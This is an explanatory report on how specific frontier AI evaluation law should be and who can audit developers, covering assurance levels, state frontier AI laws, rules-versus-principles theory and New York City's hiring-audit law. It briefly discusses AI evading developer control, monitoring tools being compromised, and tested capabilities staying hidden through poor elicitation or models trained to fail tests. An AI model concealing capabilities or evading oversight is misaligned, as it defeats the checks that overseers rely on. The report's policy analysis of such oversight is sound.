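# How specific AI evaluation law should be, and who is qualified to audit AI developers

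## What AI evaluations and audits are, and why the law relies on them

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what it does with its safeguards in place. A developer worried about biological weapons might give a model several hundred laboratory problems and compare its answers with those of trained virologists. An AI audit is a structured check of a developer's claims, controls or legal compliance against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. Controls are the safeguards and procedures the developer relies on, such as a sign-off before release. An auditor of the same developer would check whether staff ran the virology test, whether they ran it on the model that went on sale, and whether anyone with the power to delay the release read the result.

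An evaluation measures a model, while an audit checks what a company says or does about it. A developer may pass an audit even when an evaluation shows that its model is dangerous, if the developer found the danger and did what its own policy required. Auditors also use evaluations as evidence, and may rerun a company's test if they doubt the result.

Writers define these terms differently. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "evaluation" for any measurement or analysis of a model or the organization behind it, and reserve "verification" for confirming a particular claim, such as how much computing power went into training. An audit, as they use the term, combines both and depends on access to non-public information. The paper is as much a proposal as a description, and some of its contributors work at METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models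 and so have a stake in how the field develops.

### Who does the checking

The developer's own staff carry out internal checks. They can see nearly everything, but their employer also wants to ship the product. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow a test's scope or sign off early to meet a launch date.

In a commissioned check, the developer hires an outsider, who brings a new perspective but usually works on the developer's terms. Most of the contracts are custom and confidential, and the developer can influence when the outsider tests, what they examine and what the public can read.

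A check is independent if the developer does not control its scope, methods or conclusions. An academic group testing a public chatbot can do this, and so can a government institute, but outside evaluators' access is often limited. Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice as of December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users. Government bodies sometimes had more access. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed.

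The last two categories overlap. Under the Illinois law described below, a developer will choose and pay its auditor, so the audit is commissioned, but the law also calls for it to be independent.

### How much an audit can establish

An "audit" can mean anything from three weeks with a test account to permanent monitoring of a data center. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to keep readers of an audit report from confusing the two. At each higher level, the auditor takes less on trust.

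| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | Evidence | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box access (sending inputs, reading outputs) to several versions of one system, with some safety filters off; written statements from the company | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; limited attempts to break safeguards; a few interviews | Abilities that only expert prompting draws out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
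| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Gray-box access (a partial view of the internals) to key systems, with all safeguards removable; samples of logs and training data; decision records | Reruns of some of the company's own tests; checks that the audited model is the deployed one; interviews across departments | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
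| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access (full internals) to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous automated monitoring; accounting for computing power; review of major decisions as they happen | Compromised monitoring tools or hardware; collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; full organizational access for several separately chosen audit teams | Hardware verification; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers | Wholly new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

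The cost figures are loose estimates, and Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to them.

The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 probably matters most for current law. An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of what the company says about itself, and might report finding no evidence in three weeks of testing that the system can reliably assist novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, and might report that it had reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other professions would not count AAL-1 work as an audit. They still recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

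In January 2026 they judged AAL-1 achievable, and counted METR's review of a risk report by the AI developer Anthropic among the first examples. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year, given investment in common methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They thought the upper levels would "possibly" follow in early 2027 and late 2027, but only if substantial investment began soon. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, where each side assumes that the other may cheat.

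At all four levels, auditors examine the company as well as the model, though only slightly at AAL-1. A developer runs many systems at once, including internal models with broader permissions than the public product, so a clean result on the flagship model may reveal little about the developer's riskiest system. Results also become outdated. If engineers loosen a filter or give the model a new tool the week after an evaluation, the risk changes even though the model's weights (the numbers set during training) stay the same.

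### Why lawmakers rely on these checks

A regulator can usually see only an AI developer's product and some published documents, not its training records, failed tests, security arrangements or unreleased models. Some of this information would help thieves or weapon-makers if it were published, and much of it takes an expert to interpret.

Without an outside check, the regulator has to rely on the developer's assessment of its own work. Brundage and colleagues illustrate the danger with an example from aviation, where excessive self-certification contributed to the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, in which commercial pressure overrode safety concerns. California's legislature expresses a milder concern in the findings that open its frontier AI law, reproduced in the AGORA database as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It found that major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily,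 but that not all of them report consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

Brundage and colleagues favor private auditors under public oversight rather than audits by governments themselves. They doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists, or keep up with the pace of development, and they dislike concentrating that much power over AI in one institution. This division of labor is reasonable in principle, and financial auditing already works that way, but it assumes that auditors have reliable methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) is more cautious. It says that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest, but also that experts agree little about which risks are the key ones and that it remains notoriously hard to build evaluations that measure what their designers intend. In the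 center's companion piece, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the same researchers warn that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

### What the three state laws have in common

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that follow nearly the same template. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the result a de facto national compliance standard, since developers of the most advanced models will operate in those states anyway.

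The law uses two thresholds to determine which developers it covers. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The duties center on "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

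Each large frontier developer has to publish a document called a frontier AI framework, which explains its approach to assessing and managing catastrophic risk, and then has to follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reviews its safeguards before deployment, and uses third parties.

Every frontier developer publishes a transparency report with each new model, listing basics such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large frontier developers also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

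Developers must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. California gives them 15 days, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. All three states require disclosure to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The state laws take effect on different dates, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California's took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's law and the first Illinois duties take effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's framework requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, along with an annual third-party audit requirement that California and New York do not have. Federal action could still disrupt these laws. A Trump executive order directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome,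 and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) names the California and New York laws as prime targets.

### One duty, written three ways

These laws combine rules and principles. A rule is a legal requirement that says in advance exactly what someone must do, while a principle states an aim and leaves what satisfies it to later judgment. (Legal theorists often call a principle a "standard", which is easily confused with a technical standard, a document in which a standards body sets out methods or requirements.) The revenue threshold works like a rule, and an accountant can apply it. The framework requirement is much closer to a principle, because a developer must describe how it "approaches" assessing dangerous capabilities, but the text does not specify which tests to run or what result is too risky.

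The three examples below show the difference by writing one duty, to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, as a principle, then with some detail, and then as an exact protocol. The wordings, including the numbers in the third, are illustrative and don't come from any statute.

- Before releasing a model, a developer shall take reasonable care to find out whether it has dangerous capabilities.
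- Before releasing a model, a developer shall test whether it can help make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or evade human control. The developer shall test with safety filters off, use testers with relevant expertise, make a serious effort to draw out the model's full ability, and record methods and results.
- In the 30 days before release, a developer shall put the 500 questions in the agency's biological test set to the final version of the model, ten times each, with all safety filters off. If the model answers more than 60 percent correctly, the developer shall not release it.

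Suppose a developer spends two days testing a model on its own multiple-choice biology questions, with the filters on. The model refuses most of them, and the developer releases it. This breaches the protocol because the developer used the wrong questions and left the filters on, and a clerk could establish both from the test log.

The middle wording also rules out testing with the filters on. But suppose the developer had switched them off, brought in two biologists, tested for cyberattacks and loss of control as well, and still stopped after two days. Whether that was "a serious effort" depends on how much more a skilled team would have got the model to do, and only someone who has done such testing is likely to know.

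Under the principle, nearly everything is open to interpretation. The developer can argue that two days was reasonable because the model closely resembled its predecessor. A specialist in dangerous-capability testing might find that indefensible, while a compliance consultant might accept it if the paperwork was in order. Both would be applying the same legal wording, so the outcome would depend on which of them did the audit.

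When New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine reports. The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the act into line with California's template. They specify who is covered and what to publish, but leave the choice of tests to the developer. In the bill text from the New York State Senate (2026), a framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, which is firmer than California's wording but still prescribes no test. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* keeps California's wording and will require auditors to report whether a developer has "substantially complied". Because no test is prescribed, much of that answer will depend on the auditor's judgment.

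An exact protocol still requires some judgment, because someone at the agency had to pick the 500 questions and decide that 60 percent was too high. It also requires access, because the clerk's test log is of little use unless somebody has confirmed that the model in the log is the one the public is using. That check begins only at AAL-2 on the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose.

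## When a specific rule works better than a broad principle

A specific rule is harder to write than a broad principle but easier to apply. An agency that wanted the 500-question protocol would have to pay virologists to draft the questions, try them on several models and agree on a pass mark, while a legislator can write "take reasonable care" in an afternoon. Once both are law, a clerk can apply most of the protocol, but a dispute over reasonable care needs a specialist, and perhaps a judge.

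*Rules Versus Standards*, by the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992), analyzes this trade-off and calls principles "standards", as lawyers do. Rules usually cost more to create, while principles tend to cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever later judges their conduct.

### The break-even number of cases

A simple version of the comparison takes four numbers: what each wording costs to write, and what each costs every time somebody applies it. The rule becomes the cheaper choice once the number of cases passes n*:

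n* = (writing cost of rule − writing cost of principle) / (cost per case under principle − cost per case under rule)

The fraction divides the extra cost of drafting the rule by what the rule saves in each case. For an evaluation law, each evaluation is one case, and its cost includes the auditor's time and the time the developer's lawyers spend working out what the law requires.

Suppose a rule costs $5 million to write and $0.1 million per evaluation, while a principle costs $1 million to write and $0.5 million per evaluation. The rule costs $4 million more to write but saves $0.4 million per evaluation, so the break-even number of evaluations, n*, is 10. If developers carry out eight evaluations a year between them, they reach that number in the second year.

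| | Rule | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the law | $5.0m | $1.0m |
| Total if the wording lasts one year (8 evaluations) | $5.8m | $5.0m |
| Total if the wording lasts three years (24 evaluations) | $7.4m | $13.0m |

At eight evaluations a year, a broad principle works better than a specific rule over one year but much worse over three. The rule catches up at the tenth evaluation, after fifteen months, so the choice depends largely on whether its test is still worth running by then. Faster AI progress brings the tenth evaluation sooner because developers release more models, but it also makes old tests uninformative sooner.

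An agency can revise an outdated test protocol instead of writing a new one. If it does this twice in the three years, the rule still costs less than the principle as long as each revision costs under $2.8 million. If each revision costs as much as the original protocol, the rule costs $17.4 million and the principle costs $13.0 million. An agency that keeps its test-writers on staff is more likely to keep each revision under $2.8 million than one that hires a new panel each time.

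Under the model, a specific rule works better when the law governs many similar acts. A speed limit applies to millions of drivers, so the effort of choosing the number hardly matters. Frontier AI laws apply to only a handful of developers, so this reason for preferring a specific rule is weaker.

Kaplow also considers what people do before anyone judges them. A developer that can easily find out how a rule applies to its plans is more likely to follow it. With a principle, auditors and courts decide much of what it requires only after the developer has acted, so the developer has to guess what they will accept and may well guess in its own favor.

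Lawmakers also have to decide both how detailed the law should be and when the details should be settled. Kaplow's *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012) treats these as separate choices. A compute threshold and a sixty-page test protocol are both rules, because lawmakers or officials settle them in advance, but the threshold is far cruder. Likewise, an auditor applying "reasonable care" might weigh thirty factors or look only at how many days the testing took. A rule that catches harmless models or misses dangerous ones may therefore be too simple. A more detailed rule might fix the problem, but it would take more work to draft.

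### Adding the cost of wrong decisions

The example so far doesn't account for mistakes. A bad test can allow the release of a dangerous model or prevent the release of a safe one, and both are harmful.

Suppose, with the same invented figures, that a wrong decision costs $20 million on average. Suppose also that the rule leads to wrong decisions in 5 percent of evaluations, because its questions are slightly out of date, while specialists applying the principle make them in 3 percent. Mistakes then add an average of $1 million per evaluation under the rule and $0.6 million under the principle. The $0.4 million difference cancels what the rule saves on application, so the rule never recovers its drafting cost. If the error rates are reversed, perhaps because the people applying the principle are not very good, the rule's advantage doubles to $0.8 million per evaluation, and it breaks even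 after five evaluations instead of ten.

When the risks are catastrophic, the cost of mistakes outweighs the other costs. The state laws count $1 billion in property damage from a single incident as a catastrophe. If one wording adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing such an incident in each evaluation, that costs $1 million on average, two and a half times what the rule saves in the example. Lawmakers writing for frontier AI should probably care less about drafting costs than about which wording will lead to fewer serious mistakes.

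That is hard to know in advance, partly because a fixed set of questions and specialists' judgment fail in different ways. If the 500 questions miss a route to a dangerous pathogen, they miss it for every developer. Specialists using their own judgment would choose different tests, and one might find it. But if the developers choose and pay the specialists, their mistakes could tend to favor the developers.

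### Choosing requirement by requirement

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) apply the older literature on regulation to frontier AI in *From Principles to Rules*. Most of them work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization in Oxford. They treat rules and principles as two ends of a spectrum and place each requirement on it separately, since one statute can be exact about reporting and vague about testing.

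In Schuett and colleagues' comparison, lawmakers need to know what developers ought to do before they can write a good rule. They can write a principle before anyone knows, and leave the developers, who probably have more expertise, to work it out. But this also gives companies part of the responsibility for achieving the law's aim, and Schuett and colleagues warn of gaps in accountability. Rules treat all companies alike, at least formally, while principles let a regulator be stricter with a company that has a bad record. That discretion also allows bias and arbitrary decisions.

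Both specific rules and broad principles can lead to poor compliance. A company subject to rules may do only what they literally require or look for loopholes. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, ran cleaner in emissions tests than on the road. The company also has little reason to invent a better safety measure than the one the rule prescribes. Under a principle, a cautious company may do more than it needs to and a reckless one too little, because each interprets the principle according to how much risk it is willing to take.

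They use four questions to set an upper limit on how specific a requirement should be.

- How well do experts understand the risk? It helps if they can trace the steps from a model to the harm, and if they agree with each other.
- Is it clear what behavior would reduce the risk? A rule is safer where best practices exist and work in much the same way at every company.
- How much does legal certainty matter? More certainty usually calls for more specific wording, but not always. A company may spend a fortune interpreting a long list of technical rules, and find some principles easy to follow.
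- How closely do the companies' interests match the public's? Where they diverge, lawmakers should either write a specific rule or closely supervise how companies apply a principle.

Whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should write the detail depends on each body's expertise, how quickly it can update a text, whose interests it serves, and whether a higher authority can overrule it.

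Schuett and colleagues go through nine safety practices that the UK government listed before its 2023 AI safety summit. They call their framework "a rather coarse tool" and are unsure about many of the exact positions.

| Practice | How specific a requirement should be | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Policies tying safeguards to a model's capabilities | Abstract | Experts disagree about which safeguards suit which capabilities |
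| Model evaluations and red-teaming (attempts by testers to make a system misbehave) | Abstract | The science is young, and each developer knows best how to draw out its own model's abilities |
| Reporting information about models | Quite specific | Governments know roughly what to ask for, and companies have reasons to hold it back |
| Security, including protection of model weights | In the middle | Much depends on each company's systems, but national security experts can already draft guidance |
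| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities | Fairly specific for ordinary software flaws, looser for flaws in models | Software companies have established norms, but it is often unclear how to patch a model |
| Labels on AI-generated material | Fairly specific | Drafters can adapt technical standards from other fields |
| Research on AI risks | Fairly abstract, less so for outside researchers' access | Researchers disagree about priorities |
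| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Quite abstract | The best techniques keep changing |
| Controls and audits of training data | Quite abstract | Nobody yet knows the full range of risks that a dataset can create |

Schuett and colleagues would keep requirements for evaluations fairly abstract, even in voluntary technical standards. The difficulty is elicitation, which means using better prompts, added tools or extra training to draw out what a model can do. Poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. The best approach varies between models, sometimes a great deal, and the people who know it are usually the developer's own staff.

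A statute could require "adequate" methods of testing. A slightly more specific one could name evaluations and red-teaming, list the types of capability to test, involve independent third parties and require that the results inform release decisions. The state frontier laws address some of the same points, but by requiring developers to describe their approach. In 2024, Schuett and colleagues described evaluation as "currently more art than science". The doubts that the Center for Democracy and Technology raised about evaluations in 2026 suggest that this reason for caution still holds.

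Still, "evaluations" is too broad a category for someone drafting a law. The exact protocol from the previous section contains at least five separate decisions, and the answers to the four questions differ from one decision to the next.

A law could already require developers to test the final version of the model, since the reason for doing so is clear and applies to every developer. It could also require at least part of the evaluation to be run with the safety filters off, because filters can hide a dangerous ability that a thief or a clever user could reach. A requirement to keep the complete test log would also remain useful over time. The 500 questions are much less suitable for a rule, since they could leak into training data or become too easy within months. The 60 percent pass mark is the least suitable, because it depends on how a score on a written test translates into real help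 for someone in a laboratory, and experts don't agree on that. The law could leave the questions and the pass mark to judgment.

### Principles first, then rules

Schuett and colleagues recommend that most requirements start as high-level principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and third parties would closely oversee how developers comply, while governments urgently build the capacity for that oversight. As best practices emerge and regulators learn more, the law would move toward specific rules. This demanding regime would apply only to frontier developers, since most AI systems pose smaller and better-known risks.

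This advice combines principles with heavy oversight, so a legislature that adopted only the principles would not be following it. Developers would have to share information, and regulators would need the power to investigate them and correct bad practices. Some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Before deploying a system, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Independent outsiders would test models for dangerous capabilities and check whether companies follow their own safety policies.

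Schuett and colleagues base their recommendation on several assumptions. They assume that the risks are changing and poorly understood, and that many safety practices are immature. They also assume that developers can cope with legal uncertainty and are in the best position to improve those practices, although their interests differ from the public's. Regulators are assumed to lack expertise and information, but to be better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues accept that rules might be preferable if adequate safety measures already existed and lawmakers could put them into words, if others such as academics could innovate as well as the companies do, and if legal certainty were a key aim.

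The assumption about uncertainty seems to hold for the developers, which have millions of customers and valuations in the billions. It is less clearly true of their auditors. A small testing organization that must decide whether a huge company has "substantially complied" with a vague duty faces its own legal and commercial risks and has less money to absorb them.

### The case for writing rules early

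The best argument for early rules is the imbalance between the regulator and the companies. A large developer can afford to contest every judgment an official makes. If the law says "reasonable care", the company can hire experts to testify that two days of testing was enough, and it holds most of the data needed to rebut them. It also knows what more testing would cost, which the regulator can only estimate. A rule that specifies the length and method of the test leaves much less to argue about.

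An exact legal requirement also strengthens the position of a safety team under pressure to meet a launch date, because the team can point to the law instead of only saying that the work feels unfinished. It helps an auditor whose client dislikes a finding in the same way. And if the rule is specific enough that two auditors reading the same log must reach the same answer, a developer gains little by shopping around for a lenient auditor.

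Specific rules are also easier to enforce. An agency with a small staff could check every developer against a list of simple rules, but to enforce a principle it might have to pick one company and spend a year on the dispute. This matters a good deal for a new agency with no record of winning such cases.

These advantages matter much less if the test is bad. A specific rule can ensure that a developer ran the prescribed test without showing whether the model is safe. It may even do harm if the public takes a pass as proof of safety. The case for specific rules is strongest for the parts of an evaluation that experts already agree on, and for record-keeping, where a mistake in the rule does little harm.

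### The case for keeping principles

Suppose the agency publishes its biological test set in January. A developer could then train its model to fail the questions. By the summer, new models can plan experiments and operate laboratory software, which the questions don't cover. A developer that has run the test has still complied with the rule. A duty of reasonable care would require it to keep looking for dangers, whatever its model scored.

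Principles also give companies a reason to invent better methods. A company that finds a better way to detect a dangerous ability can use it to show that it took care, whereas under a fixed protocol it would have to run the new method in addition to the old one. Schuett and colleagues give this argument a lot of weight because companies developed many of the current safety techniques. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and which they credit to OpenAI.

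Broad principles do not always prevent box-ticking. A developer can produce a thick file of policies and meeting notes to prove that it was careful, and an auditor who reads only the file will be satisfied. Schuett and colleagues find that companies' conflict of interest is a reason not to let them interpret vague duties, but also a reason to expect them to game exact ones.

### Britain's experiment in financial regulation

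British financial regulators tried principles on a large scale before the 2008 crisis. *Making a success of Principles-based regulation* (Black, Hopper and Band, 2007) describes the Financial Services Authority, then the country's main financial regulator, as the leader in this approach. The agency was proposing a significant shift from detailed rules toward broadly stated principles. British financial law still contains broad duties. For example, firms must show that treating customers fairly is at the heart of their business model.

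*Forms and paradoxes of principles-based regulation*, by the legal scholar Julia Black (2008), examined the political argument over this approach. Supporters said that principles made regulation flexible and left room for innovation, while detractors called it "simply lax regulation". Black distinguished several forms of the approach, including a formal and a substantive one. The difference matters because a rulebook can be full of principles while supervisors still work from checklists.

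Black concludes in *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation* (2010) that the reputation of principles-based regulation had taken "a severe battering" in the financial crisis. But Black adds that detailed rules did not do much better, and that supporters of the newer techniques had never expected them to.

The crisis therefore shows that a sophisticated regulator can adopt principles and still preside over a disaster, but not that exact rules would have prevented one. People who cite it as proof that principles fail are leaving out half of the evidence. Banking in 2007 is also not a close match for AI, because regulators had supervised banks for decades and had long series of data on loans and losses. AI regulators have nothing comparable for catastrophic risks.

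Black's earlier paper may be more useful to AI lawmakers than the story of the crash. In it, Black argues that principles-based regulation can be durable and effective but is vulnerable to a series of paradoxes, many of which detailed rules would not necessarily avoid. Resolving them depends on trust between the regulator and the companies. Principles can help create that trust, but its core elements must already exist for the approach to work at all.

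This fits poorly with the advice to begin AI regulation with principles. Schuett and colleagues say that a collaborative relationship between regulators and developers will be vital, but also assume that developers' interests conflict with the public's. If Black is right, the regulator cannot rely on principles to produce the missing trust. At least at first, close oversight has to take the place of trust, which requires officials who can tell good safety work from bad.

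### Does a principle need a regulator as expert as the companies?

Under a principle, an agency official has to judge a developer's choices case by case. Critics of principles doubt, as Brundage and colleagues do, that governments can hire enough people qualified to do this. If the developer's staff know far more than the official, the official will tend to accept their account, and the developer will in effect regulate itself.

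Schuett and colleagues reply that a regulator can judge a safety practice without being able to invent it, and that judging is much easier. This is often true. A competent reviewer can find the missing step in a safety case that would have taken months to write, just as a building inspector can spot a weak joint without being an architect.

Dangerous-capability tests are a harder case. When a developer reports that its model could not help design a pathogen, either the model lacks the ability or the testers failed to draw it out, and the report may look the same in both cases. To tell which, a reviewer has to estimate what better testers would have achieved, and the surest way to find out is to have better testers try. Judging this kind of evidence therefore takes nearly as much skill as producing it. The reply is weakest for evaluations, the subject on which Schuett and colleagues most want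 to keep the law abstract.

Writing specific rules also takes expertise. An agency that cannot judge whether two days of testing was enough is unlikely to write a sound test protocol, and its mistakes would bind every developer until someone corrected them. The history of American nuclear power supports this. According to Schuett and colleagues, regulators began with specific rules and moved toward principles from the 1990s, after the rules had failed to prevent accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island and had come to seem too burdensome. Those regulators initially knew more than the industry, because the US military had developed nuclear technology first. AI regulators start out knowing less than the companies, so they have even more reason to be wary of writing detailed rules on their own.

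A narrower version of the objection still holds. With a rule, the agency needs experts mainly when it writes or revises the text, and a government can borrow twenty of them from universities for six months. With a principle, it needs them every time a developer releases a model, for as long as the law lasts. This is Kaplow's trade-off again, with scarce experts in place of money. A government that can attract specialists for a short project but can't match the companies' salaries may do better with rules than the simple cost comparison suggests.

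Schuett and colleagues would let regulators call on independent experts until they have enough of their own. That helps with the shortage of expertise, but many people who understand frontier models have worked for the developers, hope to work for them, or sell them services. The regulator then has to judge whether its advisers are independent, though this requires less technical knowledge than judging the model.

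An agency with only a few good specialists shouldn't spend their time checking whether a developer tested the right version of a model or kept its logs. Exact rules can let generalists do those checks. The specialists could then concentrate on whether the testers tried hard enough, and rerun a few of the tests themselves when they are unsure.

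## What happened when specific and broad requirements were tried

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of AI software that scores or screens people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city council passed the law in 2021, and in 2023 city officials added rules specifying the calculation auditors must do.

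### An exact calculation

The auditor works out a selection rate for each group, which is the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward, and divides it by the rate of the group that did best:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median, with people grouped by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

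US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the "four-fifths rule". Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. According to the city's guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023), the law does not require any particular action based on the audit's results, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

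Suppose an employer uses the same tool to fill two jobs. The figures are invented.

| | Men who advanced | Women who advanced | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 90 of 150 (60%) | 135 of 300 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Job B | 90 of 450 (20%) | 45 of 300 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs together | 180 of 600 (30%) | 180 of 600 (30%) | 1.00 |

Women do worse than men in both jobs, and both ratios are below four-fifths. When the auditor combines the data from both jobs, the gap disappears, because a larger share of the women applied for the job that was easier to get. The city allows this, and even lets an auditor pool data from several employers who used the tool for different kinds of work. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticizes the city's guidance for this, since American employment standards are already applied to individual positions.

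Auditors can also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. The statistical reason is sound, since a ratio based on four applicants means very little. But the exclusion mostly removes Indigenous applicants from the published results, and a tool that rejected all of them could still have a clean audit.

Missing data causes more trouble because many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the city doesn't let auditors guess. If 100 applicants are known to belong to a group, 40 of them advanced, and another 50 applicants are unlabeled, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from 27 percent (40 of 150) to 60 percent (90 of 150). Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues did this calculation in *Auditing the Audits* (2025) for the audits they could find. With the unlabeled applicants assigned in the least favorable way, which they don't think is likely, 70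 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. Assuming the unlabeled applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28 percent.

### Auditors still disagreed about the exact rule

Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits, in 44 reports, that employers and software vendors had published by early November 2024. In 54 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which should be impossible because the definition divides by the highest rate. The auditors had generally made different choices about which groups to include when finding the highest rate, so even a one-line definition left room for mistakes, or at least disagreement.

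The rules on data were much looser. An auditor who decides that there are too few real applicants for a statistically significant audit may use "test data" instead. The city set no requirements for test data because it wanted to leave room for best practices to develop. One auditor used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores. In another audit, the test data gave every group the same selection rate. Neither audit shows much about how the tool treats real people.

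The city's rules specify the arithmetic at the end of an audit but little of the work before it. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The city's definition of an independent auditor has a similar gap. It requires objective and impartial judgment, and it excludes anyone who works for the employer or the vendor, who helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, or who has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either company. The city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them. Its guidance covers auditors' ties but not their skill, so a person with no training in statistics could apparently qualify.

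### Few employers published an audit

The best-known study of compliance is *Null Compliance*, by Wright and colleagues (2024). In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University looked for audits and notices from 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They searched each company's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers then checked what the students had found and wrote to the employers to ask what the search had missed.

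Researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

An employer with no audit may have broken the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right. The study therefore doesn't show that about 95 percent of employers broke the law. The sample also favored employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

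The employer's discretion comes from the definition of a covered tool. The law applies when software "substantially" assists or replaces a human decision. The city's rules narrow this to tools whose output the employer relies on alone, weighs more heavily than any other factor, or uses to overrule other conclusions. This wording is fairly specific, but only the employer knows how heavily its recruiters weigh a score. Two companies could use the same software and have different legal duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

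Employers also have a financial reason not to post their audits. The city can fine them $500 to $1,500 a day, or at most about $547,500 a year, but a bad ratio could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) drew on 16 interviews with experts and people working under the law, and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Auditors interviewed for the study described clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

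The published audits are therefore probably better than the unpublished ones. In the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues analyzed, only 2 to 4 percent of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8 (the paper's own figures differ slightly). Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of audits. These results are closer than they look, because the later study counts any audit with at least one low ratio, and a single report can contain about 30 ratios.

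### The city rarely checked

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) recounts that 75 percent of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's complaint line never reached the right department. City officials had found one problem when they looked at 32 companies' published audits, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

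City staff had a fairly exact rule but missed most of what another public body found, which is a problem for the argument that generalists can enforce a specific rule. However, the staff had also not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so poor procedure may explain more of the difference than a lack of expertise.

According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the city department responded that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but refused to look for violations that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which carries out the audits that the law requires. They report the Comptroller's view that the law allows proactive enforcement, whereas Wright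 and colleagues had written that it gives the department no power to investigate proactively.

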